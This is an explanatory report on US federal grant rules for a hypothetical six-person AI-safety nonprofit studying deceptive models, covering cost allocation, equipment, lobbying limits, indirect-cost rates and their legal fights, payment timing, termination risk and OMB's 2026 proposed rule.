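A shared computing bill has to be divided between projects, just as staff time does. Suppose the group receives a monthly invoice for $20,000, and its job logs link $9,000 to the federally funded deception project and $6,000 to the interpretability tools. The remaining $5,000 paid for storage, failed jobs and baseline runs that both teams used. If the group split that remainder in the same 60:40 ratio, the federal charge would be $12,000. The calculation takes a few minutes if researchers label each job when they launch it. Reconstructing the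 labels a year later may be impossible, especially if someone has left.

Some runs are harder to divide. The group might spend $30,000 training a deceptive model for the federal project, and months later the interpretability team might decide to test its tools on that model. The cost was arguably incurred specifically for the federal award, so the whole $30,000 could stay on that award. If both teams had planned to use the model from the start, both projects would have benefited and the group should have split the cost. A short note written before the run about who needs it and why would help settle whether to split the cost.

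Reserving processors for a year usually costs less per hour than renting them on demand, but the group may pay for time it doesn't use. The rules on idle capacity cover owned and leased equipment. They allow the cost of unused time if the capacity was reasonable at the outset and the group can't reduce that cost by using the capacity for other awards, subletting it or selling it. It is unclear whether a cloud reservation counts as leased equipment, but a usage forecast made before signing would support the charge either way.

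### The server and the $10,000 threshold

An item counts as equipment if it lasts more than a year and its unit cost is at least $10,000 or the level at which the organisation capitalises purchases in its own accounts, whichever is lower. A nonprofit that capitalises everything above $2,500 therefore has a $2,500 equipment threshold, and may want to raise it before the award begins. A computer below the threshold is a supply. If a laptop is essential to the project but the researcher also uses it for other work, the group can charge only the project's share of its cost.

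NSF's proposal guide still gives the old equipment threshold of $5,000. NSF deferred the new edition it had planned for fiscal 2026, according to its *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1*. NSF confirms that the federal threshold of $10,000 prevails over the guide. Established recipients can't always adopt the higher threshold immediately. The University of Hawai‘i, for example, had to wait for a new negotiated overhead rate, according to its *Uniform Guidance Updates*. A newcomer with no negotiated rate doesn't have that problem.

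The $60,000 server is equipment under either figure. Buying the processors separately wouldn't change this, because a unit's cost includes the parts that make it usable. The group needs written approval, which it can get by listing the server in the budget that NSF approves. NSF typically won't pay directly for general office computing, but it may fund a scientific computer that the project needs and that is "not otherwise reasonably available". The group should keep its email and website off the server, because equipment is special-purpose only if it is used solely for research or similar technical work.

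A reviewer might well ask why a project with $150,000 for cloud compute also needs a server. If renting the same capacity cost $4,000 a month, a year's rent would be $48,000, and price alone wouldn't justify a purchase for a one-year award. Security might be a better reason, for example if the experiments use model weights that the group has promised not to place on a commercial cloud. The group should also order early, because NSF's *Information for Prospective New Awardees* warns that auditors may question equipment bought within 90 days of the end of an award, and large purchases of supplies in the last 30 days. On a one-year award, that leaves about nine months to buy the server.

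### Travel, consultants and the subaward

The group has to itemise the trips in its $20,000 travel line by destination and cost. NSF normally pays no more than an economy fare, and travellers must use US airlines where available. Conference travel qualifies if it is necessary for the project or for sharing its results. The group can reimburse actual expenses or pay a daily allowance if it follows its written travel policy. If it has no written policy, federal travel rates apply.

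Presenting at a conference doesn't by itself justify charging the trip to an award. SRA International (2023), an association of research administrators, listed $4,108 in conference airfare for a lead investigator among inappropriately allocated expenses in its case studies from NSF audits. If a researcher in the example group presents one paper from each project on the same trip, the group should probably split the fare across the projects.

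The budget has no line for consultants, but the group might later want to pay an outside specialist to attack its test environment. The fee has to be reasonable for the service, and the consultant can't be an officer or employee of the group. If a proposal includes a consultant, NSF asks for the person's expertise, usual daily rate and number of days. SRA International's examples include $11,236 for laboratory consultants whose work did not appear to benefit the award, so it would be worth keeping a consultant's report or test results with the invoice. The group can't charge a grant writer's fee if it is paid only when the proposal succeeds. The group's own time spent on the proposal is normally an indirect cost, and it can't carry proposal costs from an earlier accounting period into the current one.

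The $70,000 subaward might go to a university laboratory that studies whether human reviewers notice a model's deceptive answers. The group needs a separate budget and justification from the laboratory, and NSF must approve the arrangement and the partner by name. The laboratory's costs must pass the same tests as the group's.

### Lobbying, fundraising and publicity

Many AI safety researchers talk to legislators, and some of those conversations count as lobbying. Under §200.450, a nonprofit can't charge an award for trying to influence federal or state legislation, whether by contacting legislators and their staff or by urging the public to do so. It also can't charge for attending hearings or analysing bills when that work supports such an effort.

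The rules exempt nonpartisan research. They also exempt a technical and factual presentation on a topic directly related to the award if a legislator or legislative body has made a documented request for it. A researcher could therefore charge the time spent explaining the deception results to a committee that asked in writing. To charge travel, the group would need a written request from the committee's chair or ranking minority member to testify at a regularly scheduled hearing. Comments to a federal agency on the merits of a proposed regulation are not improper lobbying, but the group would still have to show that they benefited the award.

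An employee who spends no more than 25 per cent of paid hours on lobbying in a month doesn't need to keep time logs for it, provided that the organisation hasn't materially misstated its costs in the past five years. The organisation can estimate the time instead, but it still can't charge the cost to the award.

Fundraising is generally unallowable, so the two hours spent on the donor appeal in the example week must be charged to private funds. Applying to a foundation for a specific research project may count as a proposal cost, which normally belongs in overhead. The award can pay for telling the press about its results but not for promoting the group in general, and it can never pay for alcohol.

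### What an auditor would probe

NSF's inspector general has published audits that show where recipients make mistakes. At Iowa State University, auditors questioned only $9,709, $8,749 of it for costs charged to the wrong award or in the wrong proportion (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs*, 2024). At Cornell, auditors reported six findings and $121,981 in questioned costs (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs*, 2026).

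Subawards can involve larger sums. *Subaward Issues Found in Two University Audits* (Fera, 2025) reports that the inspector general found problems with subaward expenses at Columbia and Northeastern. The Huntington News' *Northeastern refunds over $600,000 to National Science Foundation following financial audit* reports that auditors questioned $1,049,082 at Northeastern, including $104,093 without adequate support, and found misallocated salaries. These are all large universities with their own grants offices, so the audits are better evidence of which charges fail an audit than of how often a six-person group would make the same mistakes.

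For the example budget, the likely questions and the records that would answer them are:

| Line | Amount | What an auditor would ask | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $600,000 | Did each researcher spend the charged share of their time on the project? | Payroll, time splits corrected after the fact, written pay and leave policies, NSF's approval of months above the limit |
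| Cloud compute | $150,000 | Which jobs belonged to the project, and what did the group actually pay? | Invoices showing discounts, labelled job logs, the written method for splitting shared costs |
| Travel | $20,000 | Why did this award need the trip? | Receipts, the travel policy, the paper or agenda |
| Server | $60,000 | Did NSF approve it, and did it arrive in time to be useful? | Approved budget, price quotes, delivery record, usage log |
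| Subaward | $70,000 | Did NSF approve the partner, and what did the money buy? | Approval naming the partner, signed agreement, itemised invoices, results |
| **Total direct costs** | **$900,000** | | |

The server and the subaward each need a few documents, which the group can collect once. Salaries and compute make up $750,000 of the budget and need records every month, mostly from the researchers. If the group overstated the researchers' time on the project by 5 per cent, it would have to repay about $29,000, more than the travel budget.

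## Recovering overhead through an indirect-cost rate

The $900,000 budget leaves out shared costs such as the operations manager, the bookkeeper and the office lease. A federal agency pays its share of them by adding a percentage to the direct costs. Depending on the percentage, the hypothetical nonprofit could collect about $80,000 to $246,000.

### The calculation

The overhead a group recovers equals its indirect-cost rate times its modified total direct costs, or MTDC. Under the current eCFR text, MTDC includes project spending on staff pay and benefits, supplies, services and travel, plus up to $50,000 of each subaward. It excludes equipment and other capital spending, rental costs, tuition, scholarships, patient care, and support for participants such as trainees. Without the equipment exclusion, a group with a 15 per cent rate would collect $9,000 in overhead for buying one $60,000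 server.

| Budget line | Direct cost | Amount in MTDC |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cloud compute | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Travel | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Server | $60,000 | $0 |
| Subaward | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$900,000** | **$820,000** |

There is a small risk that an agency will exclude cloud costs from MTDC, which includes services but not rental costs. The definition doesn't mention rented processors, but a metered cloud bill looks more like a service than a rental. If the agency treated the $100,000 of processor time as a rental, the group would lose $15,000 of overhead at a 15 per cent rate, so it should agree on the classification with the grants officer before the award.

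An indirect-cost rate is a percentage of certain direct costs, though it is easy to misread as a share of the whole grant. On this budget, a 15 per cent rate produces $123,000, or 12 per cent of the total award. A 55 per cent rate, typical of a research university, produces $451,000, or 33 per cent of the total.

### The flat rate

An organisation with no current negotiated rate may charge a de minimis rate of up to 15 per cent of modified total direct costs (MTDC). It doesn't have to document its overhead, and it can use the rate indefinitely. It must use this rate on all its federal awards until it chooses to negotiate one, and it can't charge the same kind of cost both directly and through overhead. Agencies can't insist on a lower rate unless a statute or regulation requires one. The de minimis rate isn't available on cost-reimbursement contracts that the government issues directly, so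 a group that wins a contract instead of a grant may have to justify its overhead from the start.

For the hypothetical group, the flat rate brings the award to $1,023,000. Spending it all in one fiscal year would put the group just above the $1 million single-audit threshold. The group may choose a lower rate. At 12 per cent, it would collect $98,400 in indirect costs and the award would total $998,400, just below the threshold. Giving up the $24,600 difference would make sense if a single audit cost more than that.

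A group that joins someone else's project may recover less overhead. Under MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*, the ceiling for the university's partners is still 10 per cent if the sponsor issued the main award before October 2024, and partners can't use the de minimis rate at all if the sponsor caps overhead.

NIH is the main exception among the large research agencies. On 20 April 2026, NIH (2026) withdrew the 15 per cent rate and the newer definition of MTDC. Its ceiling is 10 per cent again, and Harvard OSP's *NIH Update* (2026) records that only the first $25,000 of each subaward now counts toward MTDC. Harvard's research finance staff had to review subaward charges on awards dating back to July 2025 and move some charges between accounts. On an NIH award, the hypothetical group's MTDC would be $795,000 and its overhead $79,500.

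NIH attributed the change to a provision in its 2026 appropriations act that keeps older rules on indirect costs in force. Congress has renewed versions of that provision since 2018 to protect negotiated rates, which mostly benefit universities and hospitals. NIH had allowed the higher flat rate in January 2025 while an earlier version was in force, so its reading of the law seems to have changed. As NIH now applies it, the provision has lowered the rate for organisations that never negotiated one, such as small research groups.

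If the group's true overhead is 30 per cent of the $820,000 base, its share for this project is $246,000, and the possible outcomes are:

| Rate | MTDC | Overhead recovered | Overhead left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| De minimis at NIH, 10% | $795,000 | $79,500 | $166,500 |
| De minimis at most agencies, 15% | $820,000 | $123,000 | $123,000 |
| Negotiated, 30% | $820,000 | $246,000 | $0 |

### Negotiating a rate

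To get the full $246,000, the group would have to show a federal agency how much it spends on overhead. Normally the agency that gives an organisation the most direct funding negotiates the rate, and other agencies must accept it unless a statute, a regulation or an approved exception allows otherwise. With one NSF award, the group would negotiate with NSF. If it received federal money only through a university, the university would be responsible for negotiating the rate.

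Nonprofits can calculate an indirect-cost rate by one of three methods. The simplest suits an organisation that has one main function or relatively few federal awards. The organisation sorts a year's costs into direct and indirect, removes unallowable items and capital spending, and divides the indirect total by a suitable base. An organisation whose functions use overhead to very different degrees must group its indirect costs into several pools and allocate each pool separately. Under the third method, an organisation charges shared costs such as rent directly to each project, using a measure such as floor space, and leaves only general administration in the indirect pool.

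The hypothetical group spends $396,000 a year on overhead: $160,000 for the operations manager, $110,000 for the office, $50,000 for bookkeeping and payroll, and $76,000 for insurance, legal advice and software. Its base is $1,320,000: $820,000 for the federal project, $450,000 for the privately funded one, and $50,000 for the researchers' time on fundraising. Dividing overhead by the base gives an indirect-cost rate of 30 per cent.

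Fundraising costs belong in the base even though the government won't pay for them, because the people doing the fundraising also use the office and the payroll service. If the group left these costs out, its rate would rise to 31.2 per cent and it would overcharge the award by almost $10,000.

The group could use direct pay and benefits as the base instead of MTDC. Dividing the same $396,000 by its $1 million of direct pay and benefits would give a rate of 39.6 per cent. The group would then recover $237,600 on the federal project's $600,000 of pay, which is $8,400 less than it would recover at 30 per cent of MTDC, even though the rate is higher. Two organisations' rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same base.

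A nonprofit that doesn't use the de minimis rate must submit its first indirect-cost proposal as soon as it learns it will receive an award, and no later than three months after the award takes effect. The proposal must show how the group calculated the rate. Someone at or above the level of vice president or chief financial officer must certify that it contains no unallowable costs, such as lobbying or entertainment. In a group of six, that person is probably the director. The rules set no deadline for the agency's answer, so the group can't count on having a rate before it starts spending.

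The type of rate determines whether money changes hands again later:

- A **predetermined** rate is an estimate that neither side adjusts afterwards. The agency needs past experience and a reliable projection of costs to agree to one.
- A **fixed** rate is also an estimate, but any error carries forward into a later year's rate.
- A **provisional** rate is temporary. After the year ends, the agency sets a **final** rate from actual costs, and the two sides settle the difference.

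A newcomer will probably get a provisional rate because it has little experience to support a predetermined one, and an agency cannot agree to a fixed rate if most of the organisation's federal awards will expire before the carry-forward can happen. That rule applies to a group whose only federal award lasts one year.

Under a provisional rate, private fundraising can affect a federal grant. If the group won another private project and its base grew to about $1,467,000 while overhead stayed the same, the final rate would be 27 per cent, and the group would owe the government $24,600. If it lost $220,000 of private work instead, the final rate would be 36 per cent, and the federal award's share of overhead would rise by $49,200. The award has a fixed total, though, so the extra might have to come out of the research budget.

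If the agency later finds unallowable costs in the proposal, the group must also refund the federal share with interest, whatever type of rate it has. A $20,000 lobbying bill in the overhead pool would cost the group about $12,400 for this award. The agency would assume the same proportion of unallowable costs for every year whose rate came from that proposal.

After the first agreement, a nonprofit must submit a new proposal within six months of the end of each fiscal year, unless the agency grants a one-time extension of up to four years. Under the rules, universities normally receive predetermined rates that last two to four years if their records support them. A small nonprofit may therefore have to submit proposals more often than a large university.

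Each percentage point above 15 is worth $8,200 to the hypothetical group on this award. If preparing and defending the proposal cost $30,000 in accountants' fees and staff time, the group would need a rate of almost 19 per cent to break even. At 30 per cent it would recover far more than it spent, if the award had room for the extra overhead. A group expecting only one federal award with a smaller payroll might reasonably take the flat rate and cover the rest of its overhead from other funds.

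### What a university's rate pays for

A university's rate has two parts. The facilities part covers depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on certain debt, maintenance, utilities and the library. The administrative part covers central and departmental management, the grants office, and student services to the extent that they support research.

The rules have capped the administrative part at 26 per cent of MTDC since the early 1990s, but they do not cap the facilities part. At a university with a 55 per cent rate, at least 29 points must therefore come from facilities. On the example budget, that means at most $213,200 for administration and at least $237,800 for facilities.

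The rules for nonprofits have no such cap. In the hypothetical group's rate, administration accounts for about 22 points and the office for about 8, so the group's administrative overhead is not far below the university's maximum. The two differ most in building costs. These figures are invented, but a six-person group with a full-time operations manager will have a fairly high administrative rate almost regardless of its rent, because the manager's salary is spread over so few research salaries.

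Universities also have an easier way to claim administrative overhead. A university may claim a fixed allowance of 24 per cent of MTDC, or 95 per cent of its last negotiated administrative rate if that is lower, without preparing a new proposal for its administrative costs. It must still document its facilities costs. A nonprofit that wants to avoid documentation can claim at most 15 per cent of MTDC for all its indirect costs. On the example budget, the university's allowance would be worth up to $196,800, compared with $123,000 for the nonprofit.

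### The attempts to cap overhead at 15 per cent

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every grantee a standard indirect-cost rate of 15 per cent instead of negotiated rates. The cap would have applied immediately to universities' existing grants and to other organisations' new awards. The Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense followed with their own caps between April and June, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *Congressional Relief from Indirect Cost Rate Caps for Grantees* (2025). The NSF and Defense caps covered only universities.

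NIH argued in part that private foundations often pay universities 15 per cent or less. University associations replied that foundations classify costs differently, so the percentages aren't comparable.

Capping overhead at 15 per cent of MTDC would not have affected a nonprofit already using the flat rate, except by preventing it from negotiating a higher one. The Energy Department's cap for nonprofits was much harsher because it limited overhead and employee benefits together to 15 per cent of the total award. The hypothetical budget includes about $120,000 of benefits, which would have left less than $18,000 for overhead.

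Universities, their associations and several states sued over the NIH cap. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked it in April 2025, and the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. The appeals court held that the cap "violates the congressionally enacted appropriations rider and HHS's duly adopted regulations", as quoted in APLU's *First Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Block on NIH Cuts F&A* (2026). HHS is the health department that includes NIH, and a rider is a condition Congress attaches to a spending law.

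Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, explains the judges' reasoning. The regulations let NIH depart from a negotiated rate for a single award or a class of awards, but not set a universal rate. They also required NIH to announce the change and apply it in separate steps, and NIH did both at once. The government argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money. The judges disagreed because the plaintiffs were challenging a general policy, not the withholding of money under particular grants.

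Courts also ruled against the other agencies' university caps. *FABBS's Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case (2026)*, from the federation of behavioural and brain science associations, reports that the administration let the deadline for Supreme Court review pass and dropped its appeals in the other cases. Venable's list of lawsuits up to December 2025 includes a successful challenge to the limit on state and local governments in the Energy Department's second set of caps, but none to the limit on nonprofits.

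In its 2026 appropriations acts, Congress told NSF, NASA and the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments to keep applying negotiated rates as they did in fiscal 2024, according to *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by APLU, the public universities' association. The Energy provision covers all the indirect-cost rates in the relevant section, not only negotiated ones, so it seems to rule out the cap on nonprofits too. In a statement accompanying one of the acts, Congress also directed OMB not to propose or finalise a rule that would change how negotiated rates work. The 2026 defence authorisation act bars the Defense Department from changing rates until it has developed an alternative that lowers them for both universities and nonprofits and allows time for the transition.

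The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request again proposed capping NIH indirect-cost rates at 15 per cent and removing the rider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). OMB's 2026 proposed rule leaves rate negotiation unchanged, but Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* notes that the rule would favour institutions with lower rates when all else is equal.

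The Senate's spending bills for fiscal 2027 would keep the 2024 negotiated rates, according to the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. House committees have approved similar language for NSF and the Energy Department. Neither chamber's bills had become law by late November 2026, and the stopgap law funding the agencies expires on 11 December. A group preparing a proposal can budget on the existing system for now but should check the rules again before accepting an award.

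### The FAIR model

The Joint Associations Group, which university and research associations formed in response to caps on indirect costs, has proposed replacing negotiated rates with the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the model divides overhead into two categories. The first covers support that an institution can trace to particular projects, such as laboratory space, information services, regulatory compliance and oversight of the award. The institution would budget most of these costs in dollars for each project. The second covers general operations, such as human resources and purchasing, and could not exceed 15 per cent of the total award.

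If the model applied in this way to the hypothetical nonprofit, the group could charge about $68,000 for the project's share of the office and up to about $171,000 for general operations. It would recover about $239,000 of its $246,000, almost twice what it would get under the flat rate, without negotiating a rate. But it would have to justify the office cost project by project.

Venable warns that smaller grantees could lose out in a system designed around large research institutions. Moving shared costs into many separately allocated pools complicates accounting, and agencies might treat the same charge differently. The six-person group would have only one award to cover the cost of new accounting software, which a university can spread over hundreds.

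In the statements accompanying its 2026 spending acts, Congress said that FAIR deserved further consideration, but it kept the current system. The Joint Associations Group has since asked appropriators to advance FAIR in fiscal 2027. FABBS reports that FAIR's supporters want Congress to adopt it across the government with a two-year transition. The current system would continue until every agency was ready. The House language that APLU had compiled by August 2026 preserves existing rates and does not adopt FAIR.

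### Evidence on under-recovery

There is more evidence about universities than about nonprofits. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat studied 354 NIH-funded institutions in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service summarises their results. Negotiated rates averaged 58 per cent, but effective rates, which measure what institutions actually received for overhead, averaged 42 per cent. They also estimated that a 15 per cent cap would cost most universities 15 to 20 per cent of their annual NIH funding.

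Part of the gap between 58 and 42 arises because MTDC excludes equipment, tuition and large subawards, which therefore attract no overhead. In the example, a university with a 55 per cent rate would receive overhead equal to only 50 per cent of its direct costs, even if the government paid the full negotiated amount. The gap therefore doesn't prove that universities lose money. To show a loss, a study would have to compare the payments with what the institution spent.

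Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026) compares overhead at universities with overhead at federal and industrial laboratories. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, the study concludes that universities usually pay indirect costs first and recover only part of the government's share. The AAU also cites its finding that a RAND Corporation analysis from 2000 still holds, which put overhead at 31 per cent of total research costs at universities, 33 per cent at federal laboratories and 36 per cent at industrial ones. The AAU was one of the two associations that commissioned the new study, and Attain noted that different accounting practices make the sectors hard to compare. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the precise percentages suggest, but it counts against the view that universities' overhead is unusually high.

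Universities recovered $17.7 billion in overhead in 2023, according to *The Potential for an Innovation Winter (2026)*, which estimates that capping the indirect-cost rate at 15 per cent for all research spending would shift almost $9 billion of costs to them. A cap on federal grants alone would probably shift less, because federal agencies funded only $53 billion of the $102 billion of university research that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026).

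The best-known federal evidence on how nonprofits recover indirect costs is an old report, GAO's *Nonprofit Sector* (2010), which examined organisations that help deliver federal services. It found that reimbursement of their indirect costs varied widely between grants, depending on the practices of federal, state and local governments. According to NonProfit PRO's summary of the report, nonprofits cut services or back-office functions when reimbursement fell short. An alignment group does different work but could easily respond in the same way, by postponing the hire of a finance manager, which would make its next federal award harder to administer.

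GAO wrote its report before the de minimis rate took its present form, so the findings can't show how often nonprofits lose money at 15 per cent. The hypothetical group would break even at that rate only if its annual overhead were $198,000 or less. Its operations manager and bookkeeping alone cost more than that.

### Advantage or reimbursement

On the example budget, a university with a 55 per cent rate would collect $328,000 more than the nonprofit using the flat rate. The system may reward universities for being large, or the difference may reflect the laboratories, libraries and compliance offices that universities have to pay for and a small group doesn't.

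Most of the evidence on how rates are set supports the view that indirect-cost payments are reimbursement. A negotiated rate is based on recorded costs, the administrative part is capped, and the facilities part pays for buildings that the small group doesn't own. Because of the university's overhead, the same research would also cost the government more there, at $1,351,000 compared with $1,023,000 at the nonprofit. When a programme's ceiling includes overhead, a high rate leaves less for research. If all direct costs counted towards MTDC, a $1.5 million award would leave about $968,000 for research at a 55 per cent rate and $1,304,000 at 15 per cent.

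That lower price may not help the nonprofit win, because neither of NSF's two review criteria rewards low overhead. Higher rates also don't necessarily lead to better research. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, a study of mental health grants, notes that the same project can cost the public considerably more at one institution than at another, and cites an earlier investigation that found rates from 20 to 85 per cent.

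Reimbursement also matches actual overhead less closely for AI safety than for laboratory science. A university normally has one rate for all its organised research on campus, so a team that studies language models on rented cloud servers pays the same percentage as a team that uses a chemistry laboratory. Part of the AI project's overhead may support buildings its researchers never enter, so a rate that is accurate for the university as a whole can be too high for that project.

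The Congressional Research Service notes that some people worry the process of negotiating rates lacks transparency and gives universities little reason to reduce costs. In a 2017 review, GAO found that NSF did not consistently take steps to ensure that it paid no more than its fair share of indirect costs. Indirect costs made up 16 to 24 per cent of NSF's annual award funding from 2000 to 2016, so even small errors in the rates would affect a good deal of research money.

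Universities' clearest advantage is scale. One extra percentage point on the indirect-cost rate is worth $8,200 to the hypothetical group, but $5 million to a university with $500 million of federal research costs in its base. The university can afford specialists to document every eligible expense. The nonprofit may rationally accept 15 per cent even when its true rate is 30 per cent, because it doesn't know whether it will win a second award.

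Donors then have to cover the unpaid $123,000, about 12 cents for every federal dollar. A group with unrestricted donations can use those, but a group whose donors fund only named projects may have to turn down the award or run it without enough administrative staff.

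## Weighing the terms: payment, termination and the rules proposed in 2026

A group that wins a federal award can still turn it down. Before accepting, the hypothetical nonprofit needs to know how long it will wait to be paid and what happens if the agency cancels the project partway through. The current Uniform Guidance and the award document cover both, but OMB proposed in May 2026 to rewrite many of the rules.

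### Advance payment and reimbursement

Under §200.305 of the current eCFR text, an agency must normally pay a nonprofit in advance if it has, or is willing to set up, written cash procedures and an adequate accounting system. The nonprofit may request only what it needs immediately, such as about $23,000 shortly before it pays its researchers for two weeks of work on the project.

An agency can instead pay by reimbursement if the group doesn't meet those standards or if the award makes reimbursement a specific condition. The agency must then pay each claim within 30 calendar days unless it reasonably believes the claim is improper. If the group lacks the cash to wait, the agency may offer a working capital advance for an initial period and then switch to reimbursement. It doesn't have to, so the group should ask before accepting the award.

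A group waits longer than 30 days to be reimbursed for its work. Suppose the project starts on 1 January, the group claims once a month, and its bookkeeper takes ten days to close the accounts. If the agency takes the full 30 days to pay, the money for January arrives around 12 March, and by then the group has financed ten weeks of work.

| How the agency pays | Weeks financed | Researchers' pay | All direct costs |
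|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, but four weeks late | 4 | $46,000 | $69,000 |
| Fortnightly claims, paid on time | 7 | $81,000 | $121,000 |
| Monthly claims, paid on time | 10 | $115,000 | $173,000 |
| Monthly claims, paid four weeks late | 14 | $162,000 | $242,000 |

These amounts are based on even spending over the year. Buying the $60,000 server in the first month would add roughly $50,000 to each total. Claiming every two weeks reduces the working capital the group needs by about $50,000 but adds bookkeeping. Borrowing $173,000 at 9 per cent would cost almost $16,000 a year in interest, which the group couldn't charge to the award because the cost principles don't allow interest on working capital.

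Late payment is a realistic risk. In February 2025 three university associations complained to the White House about disrupted cash flow, unclear compliance requirements and abrupt project terminations, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University coalitions submit letter about disruptions to federally supported research* (2025). The stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December 2026 should not itself interrupt payments. Active awards can keep drawing money under it, although agencies generally can't start new programmes, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). If Congress lets the funding lapse, approvals and payments could slow, so a group expecting its first payment in December or January should have a few months of cash in hand.

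### The current termination clause

An agency can terminate an award if the recipient breaks its terms. Where the law permits, the current guidance also lets an agency terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", even if the recipient has followed every rule. OMB introduced that wording in 2020. It applies through the terms of each award, and agencies haven't included it consistently, so a group should look for it in the award document and in any general conditions the document incorporates.

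The second Trump administration has used such clauses widely. CRS reports that the administration paused payments and terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because it considered them inconsistent with its policies. That total covers all kinds of federal grants, so it doesn't show how likely an agency is to terminate a research award, let alone one for AI safety.

The reason for a termination affects the group's rights. If the agency alleges noncompliance, it must give the group a chance to object and present its case. The guidance doesn't require a hearing when an agency terminates because its priorities have changed, though another law might. Without a hearing, the group may have to sue, which could easily cost a large part of the money in dispute.

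### What a terminated recipient can still claim

The group can claim allowable costs up to the date of termination. It can also claim some later costs if it committed to them properly before that date, did not do so in anticipation of termination, and can't reasonably cancel them. It can't claim costs from commitments made after that date unless the agency authorises them.

Suppose the agency terminates the hypothetical award after six months. The group has spent $450,000 of its direct costs and expected to spend another $450,000, including $300,000 on researchers' pay. If their contracts require four weeks' notice, the group can probably claim the $46,000 it must pay them for project time during that period. Keeping the team together for the remaining 22 weeks would cost $254,000, which the agency wouldn't pay. The group would also lose up to $61,500 of overhead at the 15 per cent rate,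 so it would need as much as $315,000 from other sources.

The loss also depends on the cloud contract. If the group had reserved a year of processor time for $100,000, it would still owe $50,000 after six months. It could try to claim that amount, but only after making reasonable efforts to cancel the reservation or use the processors for other work. Renting on demand costs more but leaves little to cancel, so it may be worth the higher price if the award could end early.

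Severance pay is harder to recover. The cost principles allow it when a law, an employment agreement or an established policy requires it, but the unusual payments that follow a mass layoff need prior federal approval. A six-person group that has never laid anyone off may have no severance policy, and writing one after the termination notice arrives would look like an attempt to increase the claim.

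Reimbursement makes termination riskier for the group. If the group submits monthly claims, the agency could owe it $173,000 for completed work on the day the agency cancels the award. The group would have to wait for that money while also finding funds for future salaries.

### Why a small group carries more of the risk

The hypothetical group spends about $1.8 million a year, and the federal award, including overhead, would pay for 57 per cent of that. For a university with $500 million of federal research costs, the same award would be about 0.2 per cent of those costs. The university could move some of the researchers to other grants or support them for a few months from its own funds. Some universities also have endowments, although donors often restrict how the income is used.

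If the group faced a 5 per cent chance of losing $315,000, its expected loss would be only about $16,000. In most years it would lose nothing, but losing the full amount might force it to lay off its researchers. A university with 500 similar awards and the same risk on each would expect to lose about 25 of them and could plan for that.

That comparison assumes terminations are independent, but they may not be. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* accuses the administration of using grant funding to pressure institutions. An administration in dispute with a university could cancel many of the university's awards at once, whereas a small alignment group is a less obvious target. A change of policy on AI research could still affect both.

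Reserves can protect a small group as well as an endowment can. Redwood Research, for example, could have covered a $315,000 loss with the reserves it held at the end of 2024. A group without such reserves could ask a private donor to promise a fixed sum if the government cancels the award. The donor would pay nothing in most cases, and if the award were cancelled, the group could keep its staff while it looked for other funding.

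### What the 2026 proposed rule would change

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", on 7 August 2025. It called for political appointees to review discretionary awards, meaning those for which an agency chooses the recipients, and instructed OMB to make such awards easier to terminate. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) is the proposal that followed. These are the changes that would affect a small research group most:

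| Term | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The agency reviews each proposal's merit | Senior appointees also review proposals before award |
| Termination | Possible when an award no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | Possible whenever termination is in the agency's interest |
| Suspension | Mainly a remedy for noncompliance | Possible whenever suspension is in the agency's interest |
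| Publication costs | Generally allowable | Unallowable unless a statute requires them or the agency approves them in advance |
| Conference attendance | Allowable if necessary and reasonable | Allowable only if the agency approves it in the award terms |
| Fixed amount awards | Available within limits | Abolished unless a statute authorises them |
| Payment requests | No written justification for each request | A justification linking each request to specific work, once agencies have systems to collect it |

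Senior appointees would check whether each selected proposal fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Awards would have to advance the President's policy priorities where applicable, and peer review would remain advisory. If appointees rejected one in ten of the proposals an agency would otherwise fund, the expected time per NSF award would rise from 622 hours to 691, because the time spent writing those proposals would not lead to awards.

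It is hard to predict how appointees would judge AI safety research. OMB's examples of wasteful spending include "AI-powered social media censorship tools". A study of deceptive models has little to do with censorship, but a group seeking funds for work on filtering harmful output might have to explain how its project differs from such tools.

The termination clause would let an agency end an award that no longer serves programme goals, federal priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". Agencies would have to include the clause in almost every discretionary award. The termination notice would have to summarise the reason, not just cite the clause, and invite the recipient to submit a short statement about its costs. The agency could then allow further costs at its discretion. It wouldn't have to report a discretionary termination in SAM.gov, so the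 termination need not appear on the group's record there.

Suspension could do nearly as much damage. OMB modelled the provision on the stop-work orders used in federal contracts, which can last 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. A three-month stop would leave the hypothetical group with $150,000 of researchers' pay that it might not be able to charge to the award. Agencies would have to consider the effect on budgets and schedules, but the group would still have to reduce its costs where it reasonably could.

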